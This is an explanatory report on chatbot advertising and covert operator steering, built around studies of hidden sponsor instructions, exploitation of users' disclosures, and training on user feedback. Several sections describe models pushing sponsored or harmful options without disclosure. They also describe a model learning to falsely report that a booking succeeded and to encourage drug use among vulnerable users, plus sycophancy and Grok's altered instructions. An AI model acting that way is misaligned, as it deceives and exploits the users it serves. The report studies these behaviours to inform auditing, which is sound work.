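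Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, political views or sexual orientation for advertising. This promise goes further than a rule about where ads appear, because it covers how a conversation can affect ads elsewhere. But it depends on Meta recognising those subjects. For instance, a question about maternity leave reveals a probable pregnancy without mentioning health.

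Google brought ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). It also sells ads in AI Mode, the chat-like version of its search engine. The marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found that ChatGPT and AI Mode both showed ads for about 25% to 30% of commercial queries, as Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*. These figures cover only commercial queries, and many people use chatbots for homework, code or companionship. Microsoft experimented with ads in Copilot before OpenAI did in ChatGPT.

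Smaller chatbots often rely on outside companies to find advertisers, and their controls can be much weaker. In March 2026 a reporter for The Capitol Forum, an investigative news service, held 52 conversations with DeepAI, a chatbot that people can use without an account. The reporter claimed to be 12 in each one and asked about subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation and immigration status. The Capitol Forum's *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026) reports that ads appeared in 45 of the 52.

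The safety rules of DeepAI's chatbot evidently had little effect on the advertising. In one conversation, the "12-year-old boy" wrote that he was struggling with depression and asked about medication, and DeepAI displayed an ad for a $39.99 meditation course that promised to help end clinical depression. In another, the chatbot refused to recommend resources for gender-affirming care and then immediately showed an ad for an audiobook about being transgender.

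DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, said that the software writes the ads in near real time by combining the user's prompt with a product, and that the brands never receive the prompt. He confirmed that DeepAI works with the advertising companies Koah and Thrad, but Koah denied serving the ads, and Baragona said Thrad hadn't served them either. Amazon said that the ads for its Audible service were unauthorised and came from third parties misusing its links. It can be hard to establish who placed an ad when several companies stand between the brand and the chatbot. One reporter's test shows that a chatbot with millions of visits a month used a child's most sensitive disclosures to sell products, but it can't show how common such ads are.

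Some operators refuse ads. Anthropic, for example, keeps Claude ad-free and has made this a selling point. eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* describes a public dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI just before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. The operator of an ad-free service has no advertisers to please but still has reasons to keep people subscribed. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic will eventually change its mind, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did.

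### The dispute over incentives

Critics of chatbot advertising mostly accept that advertisers can't edit ChatGPT's answers today. They argue that a company that depends on advertising could gradually adapt its chatbot to earn more from ads, even without instructions from advertisers. Longer conversations leave more room for ads, and personal details help match those ads to users. An answer that leaves a user wanting to buy something is also worth more to the company than one that solves the problem for free.

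Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI as the ad test began, made a version of this argument in a *New York Times* essay in February 2026. She did not object to all advertising, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles. But she feared that later ones would not, because the company was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules. She mainly compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had weakened its early promises about users' control over their data as its advertising business grew. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had raised a similar concern in 1998, writing that search engines funded by advertising would inherently favour advertisers over consumers.

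OpenAI has three main replies. First, it promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and says that ads and answers run on separate software. Second, it says it does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Third, it has other sources of income, including subscriptions and sales to businesses, and could lose those customers if people stopped trusting ChatGPT. In March it reported that the ad test had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures.

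The argument about other income is fairly strong for now, because OpenAI would be foolish to damage its main product for a small part of its income. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion, so the $1 billion annual rate that its ads had reached by August 2026 equals about 5% of the previous year's total. But Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to make $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, which is five times its total revenue in 2025. If it comes close to the 2030 goal, it will depend much more on advertisers relative to subscribers than it does now.

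Separate software does less to address Hitzig's concern than to prevent interference by advertisers. It can stop a tent company from buying a mention in an answer, but it can't stop OpenAI's managers from noticing that one version of ChatGPT brings in more advertising money than another and releasing it. They could do this without anyone intending to manipulate users, since a more engaging chatbot might also score well in ordinary product tests.

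The record so far partly supports both sides. OpenAI still labels its ads and offers ways to avoid them, and there is no public evidence that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers. But in less than nine months it has also expanded from a limited test to customer lists, purchase tracking and sponsored conversations. Most of these steps were compatible with its written principles, which suggests that the principles permit a lot. It is too early to tell whether Hitzig's prediction about later versions is right.

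### Which promises outsiders can check

Ad placement and labelling are the easiest to check, because anyone with a free account can see them. A website called ChatGPT Ad Library sends consumer questions to ChatGPT and records the ads that appear. It had collected at least 43,410 by October, but the collection depends on the questions the site sends, so it can't show what a typical user sees.

Researchers can also use test accounts to check whether ads reach people or topics that OpenAI says it excludes, as the DeepAI investigation did for a smaller service. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to study who gets ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. OpenAI's help pages would not have revealed that pattern. However,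 simulated accounts may lack the long personal histories that affect personalised ads, and it is hard to imitate a teenager well enough to test the age prediction.

Outsiders can only partly check the promise to keep conversations from advertisers. Reporters can buy ads to see what information the advertising software offers, as 404 Media did. Researchers can watch what a browser sends. In October 2026 the Spanish research institute IMDEA found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers, and that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after a user rejected cookies (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). Neither method can detect data that one company's servers send directly to another's.

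Answer independence is even harder to test. A researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, or before and after a company starts advertising, and count how often ChatGPT recommends that company. This might expose a large, consistent bias, but a small one could be hard to distinguish from the normal differences between replies. In the before-and-after comparison, OpenAI could also have changed the model for unrelated reasons.

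OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent is almost impossible to check from outside the company. If conversations get longer, the chatbot may have become better at holding people's attention, or more useful. To tell which, an auditor would need to know what OpenAI rewards in training and which measurements it uses to decide whether to release a new version.

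## Ways an operator could steer the answers

OpenAI's promise of answer independence covers advertisers, but it doesn't stop OpenAI, or any other operator, from changing the answers itself. An operator can do this through the hidden instructions, the sources and products the chatbot retrieves, the model's training, or saved memory. The table shows how each could change the answer given to a parent who asks for a family tent under $300.

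| Point of control | What the operator could change | What the parent sees | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Add a sentence that tells the model to favour one tent maker | A confident recommendation | Staff; users who get the model to reveal its instructions; researchers who compare many replies |
| Retrieval | Which tents the search step passes to the model, and in what order | A recommendation, perhaps with links, but not the tents left out | Staff; outsiders who compare the reply with everything on sale |
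| Training | Which kinds of reply the model learns to produce | The chatbot's usual manner | Staff who know what training rewarded; researchers, if their tests trigger the behaviour |
| Memory | Which saved facts the model receives, such as a fear of disappointing the children | A reply that seems considerate | Staff; the parent, in part, if the service shows its notes |

Biased instructions and rankings are usually deliberate. Training and memory can also steer people unintentionally. For example, if the operator rewards replies that users like, and users like flattery, the chatbot can learn to flatter them. A deliberate instruction leaves a written record inside the company, but the company may not expect the side effects of training.

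### Instructions that favour a sponsor

Hidden instructions are the easiest of the four to change, because one new sentence affects every later conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how 23 models respond to such a sentence in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). Each model played a booking assistant for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged it to favour those airlines but didn't order it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model could offer a sponsored one or an equivalent one for little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

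In a second test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers counted how often the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and how often it then failed to disclose the sponsorship. In a third test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. The table shows five of the models. Its middle column averages the rates for richer and poorer users and, where the researchers tested both, the rates with and without step-by-step reasoning.

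| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models to recommend the sponsored flight or a payday lender, but it almost never told users about a sponsorship. In the second test, the models steered users by what they praised and what they left out. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in that test.

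The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off, although the instructions didn't ask for this. On average, they recommended it 64.1% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of the time to those whose messages suggested a disadvantaged one. When the researchers told the models to serve only the customer, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight over 90% of the time.

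*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o named a payday lender in all 200 trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' average for sponsored flights fell to 1%. The replication also found that small, undocumented choices in the software could change a result by tens of percentage points, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

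Users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its instructions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) therefore advises companies to leave out anything they wouldn't want the public to read. An operator that followed this advice could still use retrieval or training to steer people.

### Instructions that exploit a disclosure

The sponsor tests mostly involved ordinary sales pressure. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addressed the concern about personal data more directly by testing whether a model with a hidden goal uses what the customer has just confided.

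Researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and asked 15 models for advice on them without giving the models a goal. For each model, they kept the decisions on which it clearly preferred one option, then instructed it to get the customer to choose the other. Each customer's message contained a disclosure, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or its opposite. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When it was told to promote the voucher, it wrote, "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly suggest" the voucher.

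A sales goal makes a model pushier with everyone, so the researchers had to separate general pushiness from targeting. They counted the replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the operator's option, and calculated

τ = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

V is the share of such replies to customers who disclosed a vulnerability, and C is the share among those who stated the opposite. The subscript is 1 if the model had a goal and 0 if it had none. If τ is above zero, the goal increased exploitation more for vulnerable customers than for the others.

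Across the nine open models, τ was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. For the newest Gemini model in the study, it was 21.6 for money worries and 19.4 for distress. The models tended to present the cost as a saving or an investment to customers who were short of money, and to offer distressed customers emotional relief.

Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers who were distressed or worried about money, but two of OpenAI's newer models did not. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3%, but when given the operator's goal, it was less likely to push the option on customers with money worries than on those without. A model can therefore resist such instructions, so an operator's ability to steer answers depends partly on which model it chooses.

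The researchers also told the models to hide the goal and write like neutral advisers. The open models then pushed less often, but their targeting of money worries barely changed, at 10.2 points. Detection programs could still recognise exploitative replies, but they mostly couldn't detect whether an operator's goal lay behind a push, scoring between 53 and 61 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Two people who judged 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the programs on examples of hidden goals raised their score on the commercial models from 53 to 84, but a real auditor wouldn't know in advance how an operator hides its goal.

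All the customers were fictional and received only one reply, so the study can't show whether a real person would have given up the refund. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments with real shoppers, most of whom didn't notice a chatbot promoting sponsored products.

### What the chatbot retrieves

An operator can also leave the instructions neutral and change what the model reads. A shopping chatbot usually chooses from a list of products that a search step supplies, and it is unlikely to recommend one that isn't on the list.

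*CAVEAT* (2026) recreates this situation with a simulated shopping site for AI agents. The site places its preferred products near the top and gives them discount badges and more prominent reviews. The reviews are unaltered and the low-stock warnings match the catalogue, so the site steers agents without fabricating anything. An agent can mistake a paid position for a sign of quality, but it can also re-sort the list.

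Travel sites have a direct reason to favour some options, because hotels and airlines pay them different commissions. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, points out that there is no place for a "sponsored" tag once a chatbot has reduced ten options to one sentence. According to Liu, nobody can currently measure whether a particular travel chatbot favours options that pay higher commissions, or by how much. Sales figures can't show this, because they rise both when the chatbot finds someone a better trip and when it persuades them to book a worse one.

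Liu's proposed audit shows the same traveller the same trip twice, once with a message from a model that knows about the commission and once with a plain list of facts. In a trial with simulated travellers, the model's message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points when one model played the travellers and by 3.50 when another did. The second result was not statistically significant until Liu enlarged the sample. Liu also chose trips that the travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, so the figures don't estimate how much real travel sites steer people.

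### How training can reward manipulation

Developers often adjust a model after its initial training by rewarding some replies and penalising others. An operator could base the rewards on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing and reflect what customers like. Training then makes highly rated replies more likely, including any comforting lies that users liked. Rewarding engagement carries a similar risk, since people may return to a chatbot because it solves their problems or because it makes them feel dependent on it.

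Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model on user feedback can teach it to single out vulnerable users. They had other language models play users and rate the replies of a small Llama model. After each round, they adjusted the Llama model towards the replies rated well and away from those rated badly.

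In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well almost all the time in both settings, but the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

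Not all real users would reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Even a few exploitable users can be enough for a chatbot to learn to give it. In a simplified example, 2 of 100 users approve only of encouragement to take drugs, and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and gives each the advice it approves of gets all 100, so training favours it.

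The model learned to do this even when only 2% of users were exploitable. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It identified exploitable users from background details, such as a hint that the person depended too much on the therapist. The result also held when the details didn't say the person was gullible. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

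The researchers' attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

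These experiments don't show how often real users reward harmful replies. The researchers considered some of their settings unrealistic, but they found similar problems in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. The finding about the 2% is the most relevant to stored conversations, because an operator's records contain the kind of background detail that the model used to recognise exploitable users.

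Researchers have tested finished models for such habits without giving them hidden instructions. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models check all the replies for six "dark patterns", meaning designs that work against the user. The patterns were favouring the developer's own products, encouraging attachment to the chatbot, sycophancy, posing as human, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it.

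On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern the prompt tested for. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 favoured its developer's products in 64% of the relevant replies, compared with 1% for Mistral 7B. Llama 3 70B encouraged attachment in 97% of the relevant replies, compared with 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sycophancy was the rarest pattern, at 13% on average.

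Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The models are also old now, and the researchers couldn't systematically test the private instructions of finished products. They concluded that some models were "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but no one can tell that from replies alone, because a model might, for example, have picked up the preference from its training text.

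### Memory and agreement

An operator decides what its chatbot saves, how it summarises a person and when it uses the summary. The operator could deliberately give the chatbot a note about someone's fears whenever they shop. Researchers have mostly studied a less deliberate effect, in which a model given more information about a user becomes more sycophantic.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The researchers counted a reply as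 sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
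| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The changes are in percentage points. In three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. When the models had a profile, the researchers also told them to personalise their replies, which may account for part of the effect. Unrelated conversations from other sources also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, so some of the increase does not come from knowledge about the user.

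Personal knowledge mattered more in a second test, in which two of the models explained political issues and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Giving the model a student's history made no significant difference on its own. Ratings rose only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, and then by up to about half a point on a four-point scale.

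Jain and colleagues built the memory profiles themselves because commercial memory systems weren't open to this kind of test. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) supports the main result with three memory systems and five models. Memory increased sycophancy more than the plain chat history did, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts from conversations. Sycophancy can also occur without memory. According to a research overview in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems approve of users' behaviour more often than people do, even when that behaviour is unsafe or unethical.

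Memory also makes steering harder for outsiders to find, because a researcher's fresh account may get different answers from a real user's. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts. When the researchers asked a model directly to recommend companies, it included Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in users' accounts. An auditor who tests only a blank account could therefore miss steering that depends on what the operator knows about someone, though such differences aren't evidence of manipulation.

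### What operators are known to have done

The clearest public cases of altered instructions come from xAI, which operates Grok. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Users noticed quickly because the replies were out of place. The change would have been much harder to spot if it had affected only questions about South Africa.

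In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering, which nobody seems to have intended. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. The case was far milder than the behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments, but it involved real users and a similar kind of reward.

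None of these cases involved using a person's stored data to steer that same person. There appears to be no public proof that any major operator has done this covertly. Operators do use conversations to choose ads, but a labelled ad below a reply is different from a hidden change to the reply. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since one person's altered answer could look like ordinary advice. Proof would probably have to come from an employee, leaked instructions or internal records a court or regulator forced the company to hand over.

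## Experiments on steering purchases and personal decisions

Researchers can test whether covert steering would work by giving a chatbot a hidden goal and seeing what people choose, which is easier than finding out whether an operator has done it. Wu and colleagues tested booking assistants with invented customers, so no real person could follow or ignore the advice. Salvi and colleagues used human participants in a study closer to ordinary online shopping than earlier experiments, which mostly offered simple choices between two options.

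### Five ways to promote a book

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each of them to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book afterwards. Software randomly marked a fifth of the titles each person saw as "sponsored", although no publisher had paid for anything. The study compared five ways of promoting these titles:

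1. **Search with placement.** Participants used an ordinary search page that showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no labels.
2. **Chat with placement.** Participants told a chatbot what they wanted, and it displayed five books. The sponsored one came first, but every book had its usual catalogue description.
3. **Chat with persuasion.** The chatbot wrote its own description of each book. Hidden instructions told it to "strongly nudge" people towards the sponsored one and never to mention the sponsorship.
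4. **Persuasion with labels.** The chatbot had the same goal, but participants received a warning that it would promote some books, and each of these carried a "Sponsored" label.
5. **Hidden persuasion.** The instructions also told the chatbot to be subtle and avoid raising suspicion.

Each participant in the chat groups used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

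| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Change in that share after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
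| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Putting sponsored books at the top of the search page made no measurable difference compared with random choice, where people would pick one 20% of the time. When the chatbot placed sponsored books without arguing for them, people chose them slightly more often than chance, but not significantly more often than with search. They chose them much more often when the chatbot argued for them, and about twice as often as chance even when it hid its persuasion.

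Epstein and Robertson found a much stronger effect of ranking on undecided voters. But they reordered all 30 of their search results, whereas the book experiment moved up only two books in ten. Regular readers also probably have firmer preferences about books than Epstein and Robertson's American participants had about Australian politicians.

The 61.2% shows that people readily follow a chatbot's recommendation, and that one paragraph of hidden instructions can decide who benefits. It doesn't show that biased advice is unusually powerful, because the study had no group whose chatbot recommended the book it judged best. Such a chatbot might have influenced people just as much.

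### How the chatbots persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues had three other language models check every book description in the three persuasion groups for eleven tactics. They counted a tactic only if all three models found it, and the results closely matched those of two human readers.

In the ordinary persuasion group, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They were 65 points more likely to explain why a sponsored book suited the reader's stated tastes, 43 points more likely to make flattering claims about it that nobody could verify from the catalogue, and 33 points more likely to cite its popularity. Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points between sponsored and other books.

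The chatbots also played down unsponsored books. These books received caveats or warnings 55 percentage points more often than sponsored ones, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. On average, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about sponsored books.

Playing down the other books seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored one. With other tactics held constant, a conversation in which the chatbot attached caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one would be about 21 percentage points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than one in which it treated them all alike. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personalisation. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each reader. Praise showed no clear effect, but the chatbots used it so consistently that there was little variation to measure.

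Much of this would look innocent in a transcript, because a caveat about a book can be true and a short description isn't a lie. To find the bias, an auditor would have to know which books were sponsored and compare how the chatbot described them with how it described the others.

The chatbots were less persuasive when instructed to avoid suspicion. They described the non-sponsored books more fully and personalised their advice less, and the share of sponsored choices fell by 20.5 percentage points. The change in tactics statistically accounts for a little over half of that drop. Operators that want to hide their influence may therefore persuade fewer users, at least with these models.

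### Noticing the steering

After choosing a book, participants answered whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of a person's picks that really were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who had noticed nothing. In the ordinary persuasion group, 22.3% noticed a bias and 80.1% of their picks were right on average:

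0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%.

The low score therefore reflects people who suspected nothing, while those who suspected something could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting. On the search page, 11.7% of people reported a bias, but only 24.4% of their picks were right, hardly better than guessing. Hidden persuasion raised no more suspicion than the search page did, though 68.0% of the picks made by the few who noticed it were right.

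The score may understate what people realised. Someone could recognise a sales pitch without calling it "bias", especially if the website had announced it. This probably partly explains why only 39.9% of the labelled group reported a bias even though everyone in it had received a warning.

### What sponsorship labels change

In the book experiment, warnings and labels disclosing the sponsorship reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the margin of error ranges from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The labelled group also took part two weeks after the ordinary persuasion group, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one or the other.

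The label may have had only a small effect, however, because the chatbots still wrote a glowing description of the sponsored book and dull ones of its rivals. To correct for this, a reader would have needed to know what praise the chatbots had left out for the other four books. The chatbots also sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested ad labels on a general-purpose chatbot. They built a website that looked like ChatGPT and divided 179 people among versions with no ads, unlabelled ads and labelled ads. In the versions with ads, software identified the topic of the conversation and built a profile of the user from the chat history. It then picked one of ten products linked to the topic, and the chatbot worked that product into its answer. A person who asked for travel ideas could receive a detailed itinerary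 for Japan because the advertiser was a Japanese travel organisation.

Even with the disclosure, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads. Many noticed the product mentions but didn't think of them as advertising. The disclosure was in the bottom right corner of the screen, and very few people clicked it. Several asked the chatbot about the ads instead, which suggests that a disclosure may work better inside the conversation.

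Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than those from the ad-free chatbot. When the ads were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. An operator that labels such ads could therefore lose trust it would have kept by leaving them unlabelled. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would have bought the products. The groups were also small. If they were about equal in size, roughly 60 people saw the labelled version, and the 49% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

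Neither experiment used ad cards like ChatGPT's, which users can skip more easily than they can filter bias out of a paragraph. The labelled book chatbot is more like OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which also combine a label with a sales pitch.

### Were people worse off?

The book experiment provides little evidence that steering harmed anyone. Because software chose the sponsored titles at random, they were on average as good as the others and cost no more. The persuaded groups also valued their choices about as much as the other groups did. When participants were offered $1 instead of the book, the share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between the five groups. Average confidence that the book was a good fit was 3.79 out of 5 in the ordinary persuasion group and 3.85 in the search group.

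The $1 offer was a crude test of people's attachment to the book they had picked, though. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar. Most evidently didn't care much about their book, so they would have been easy to persuade and the test had little attachment to measure. The comparison also covers everyone in each group, including those who chose an unsponsored book. The sponsored books were picked at random, whereas real sponsors could pay to promote poor products, or a matching system could find products that suit people better.

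Participants then learned the study's purpose and which books the system had promoted, and could choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group. The drop looks small partly because most people had already taken the dollar. In the ordinary persuasion group, 26 of the about 152 people who had kept their book (17%) now gave it up, compared with 10 of about 133 (8%) in the search group.

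This is the closest the study comes to measuring whether people would reject a choice once informed. Most stood by their book, but a noticeable minority did not, and it is hard to say that these people consented to the way the chatbot influenced them. Some may have been annoyed at the deception but still liked the book. The drop was just as large in the labelled group, so the labels evidently left out information that people considered relevant.

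In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined harm more directly by deliberately making some of the options bad. Each of the 233 participants considered three invented situations. One group dealt with purchases: a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication and a shop for clothes. The other dealt with personal problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

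Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the good option met the stated needs and budget. The harmful ones were a suspiciously cheap product that resembled an online scam, an expensive one with unnecessary features, and a low-priced one with a costly subscription. For personal problems, the good option was to tackle them constructively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

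Participants rated all four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. A scoring system gave the manipulative version 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

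| Shift after the conversation | Neutral chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal. With either set of figures, the hidden goal made harmful shifts far more common. Some people also moved to a bad option after talking to the neutral chatbot, even though nobody was trying to push them there.

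Most participants still found the manipulative chatbots helpful. For purchases, 86.8% found the chatbot with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Without being asked, 13.2% of the hidden-goal group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had a list of tactics. When the subject was a personal problem, fewer than 10% of either manipulative group did so. More participants may have had suspicions but not mentioned them.

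The decisions were hypothetical, and participants had to imagine someone else's needs and budget. A person might be more careful with their own money, or less careful when actually upset. The researchers also excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions to protect them, so the results don't cover some of the users who might be easiest to harm. All three chatbots had participants' personality scores, so the study can't show whether access to them made the manipulation more effective.

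### Hidden goals without manipulative tactics

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, adding the list of tactics made no significant difference. But the simpler version was already instructed to consider the user's vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), separated the two conditions more clearly.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, chose between two fictitious food supplements, or gave their view on a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. They then talked to Gemini for at least five turns or read information cards. In every case, the information favoured one side.

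One version of Gemini was told to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. The other had the same hidden goal but was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The table shows the share of people who switched to the promoted side after starting on the other, and the share who then committed part of a small cash bonus. The percentages come from the study's raw counts.

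| Outcome | Told to use manipulative tactics | Given only the goal | Cards, no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 65.1% | 62.3% | 35.2% |
| Staked bonus money on their investment plan | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 55.1% | 40.7% | 46.3% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

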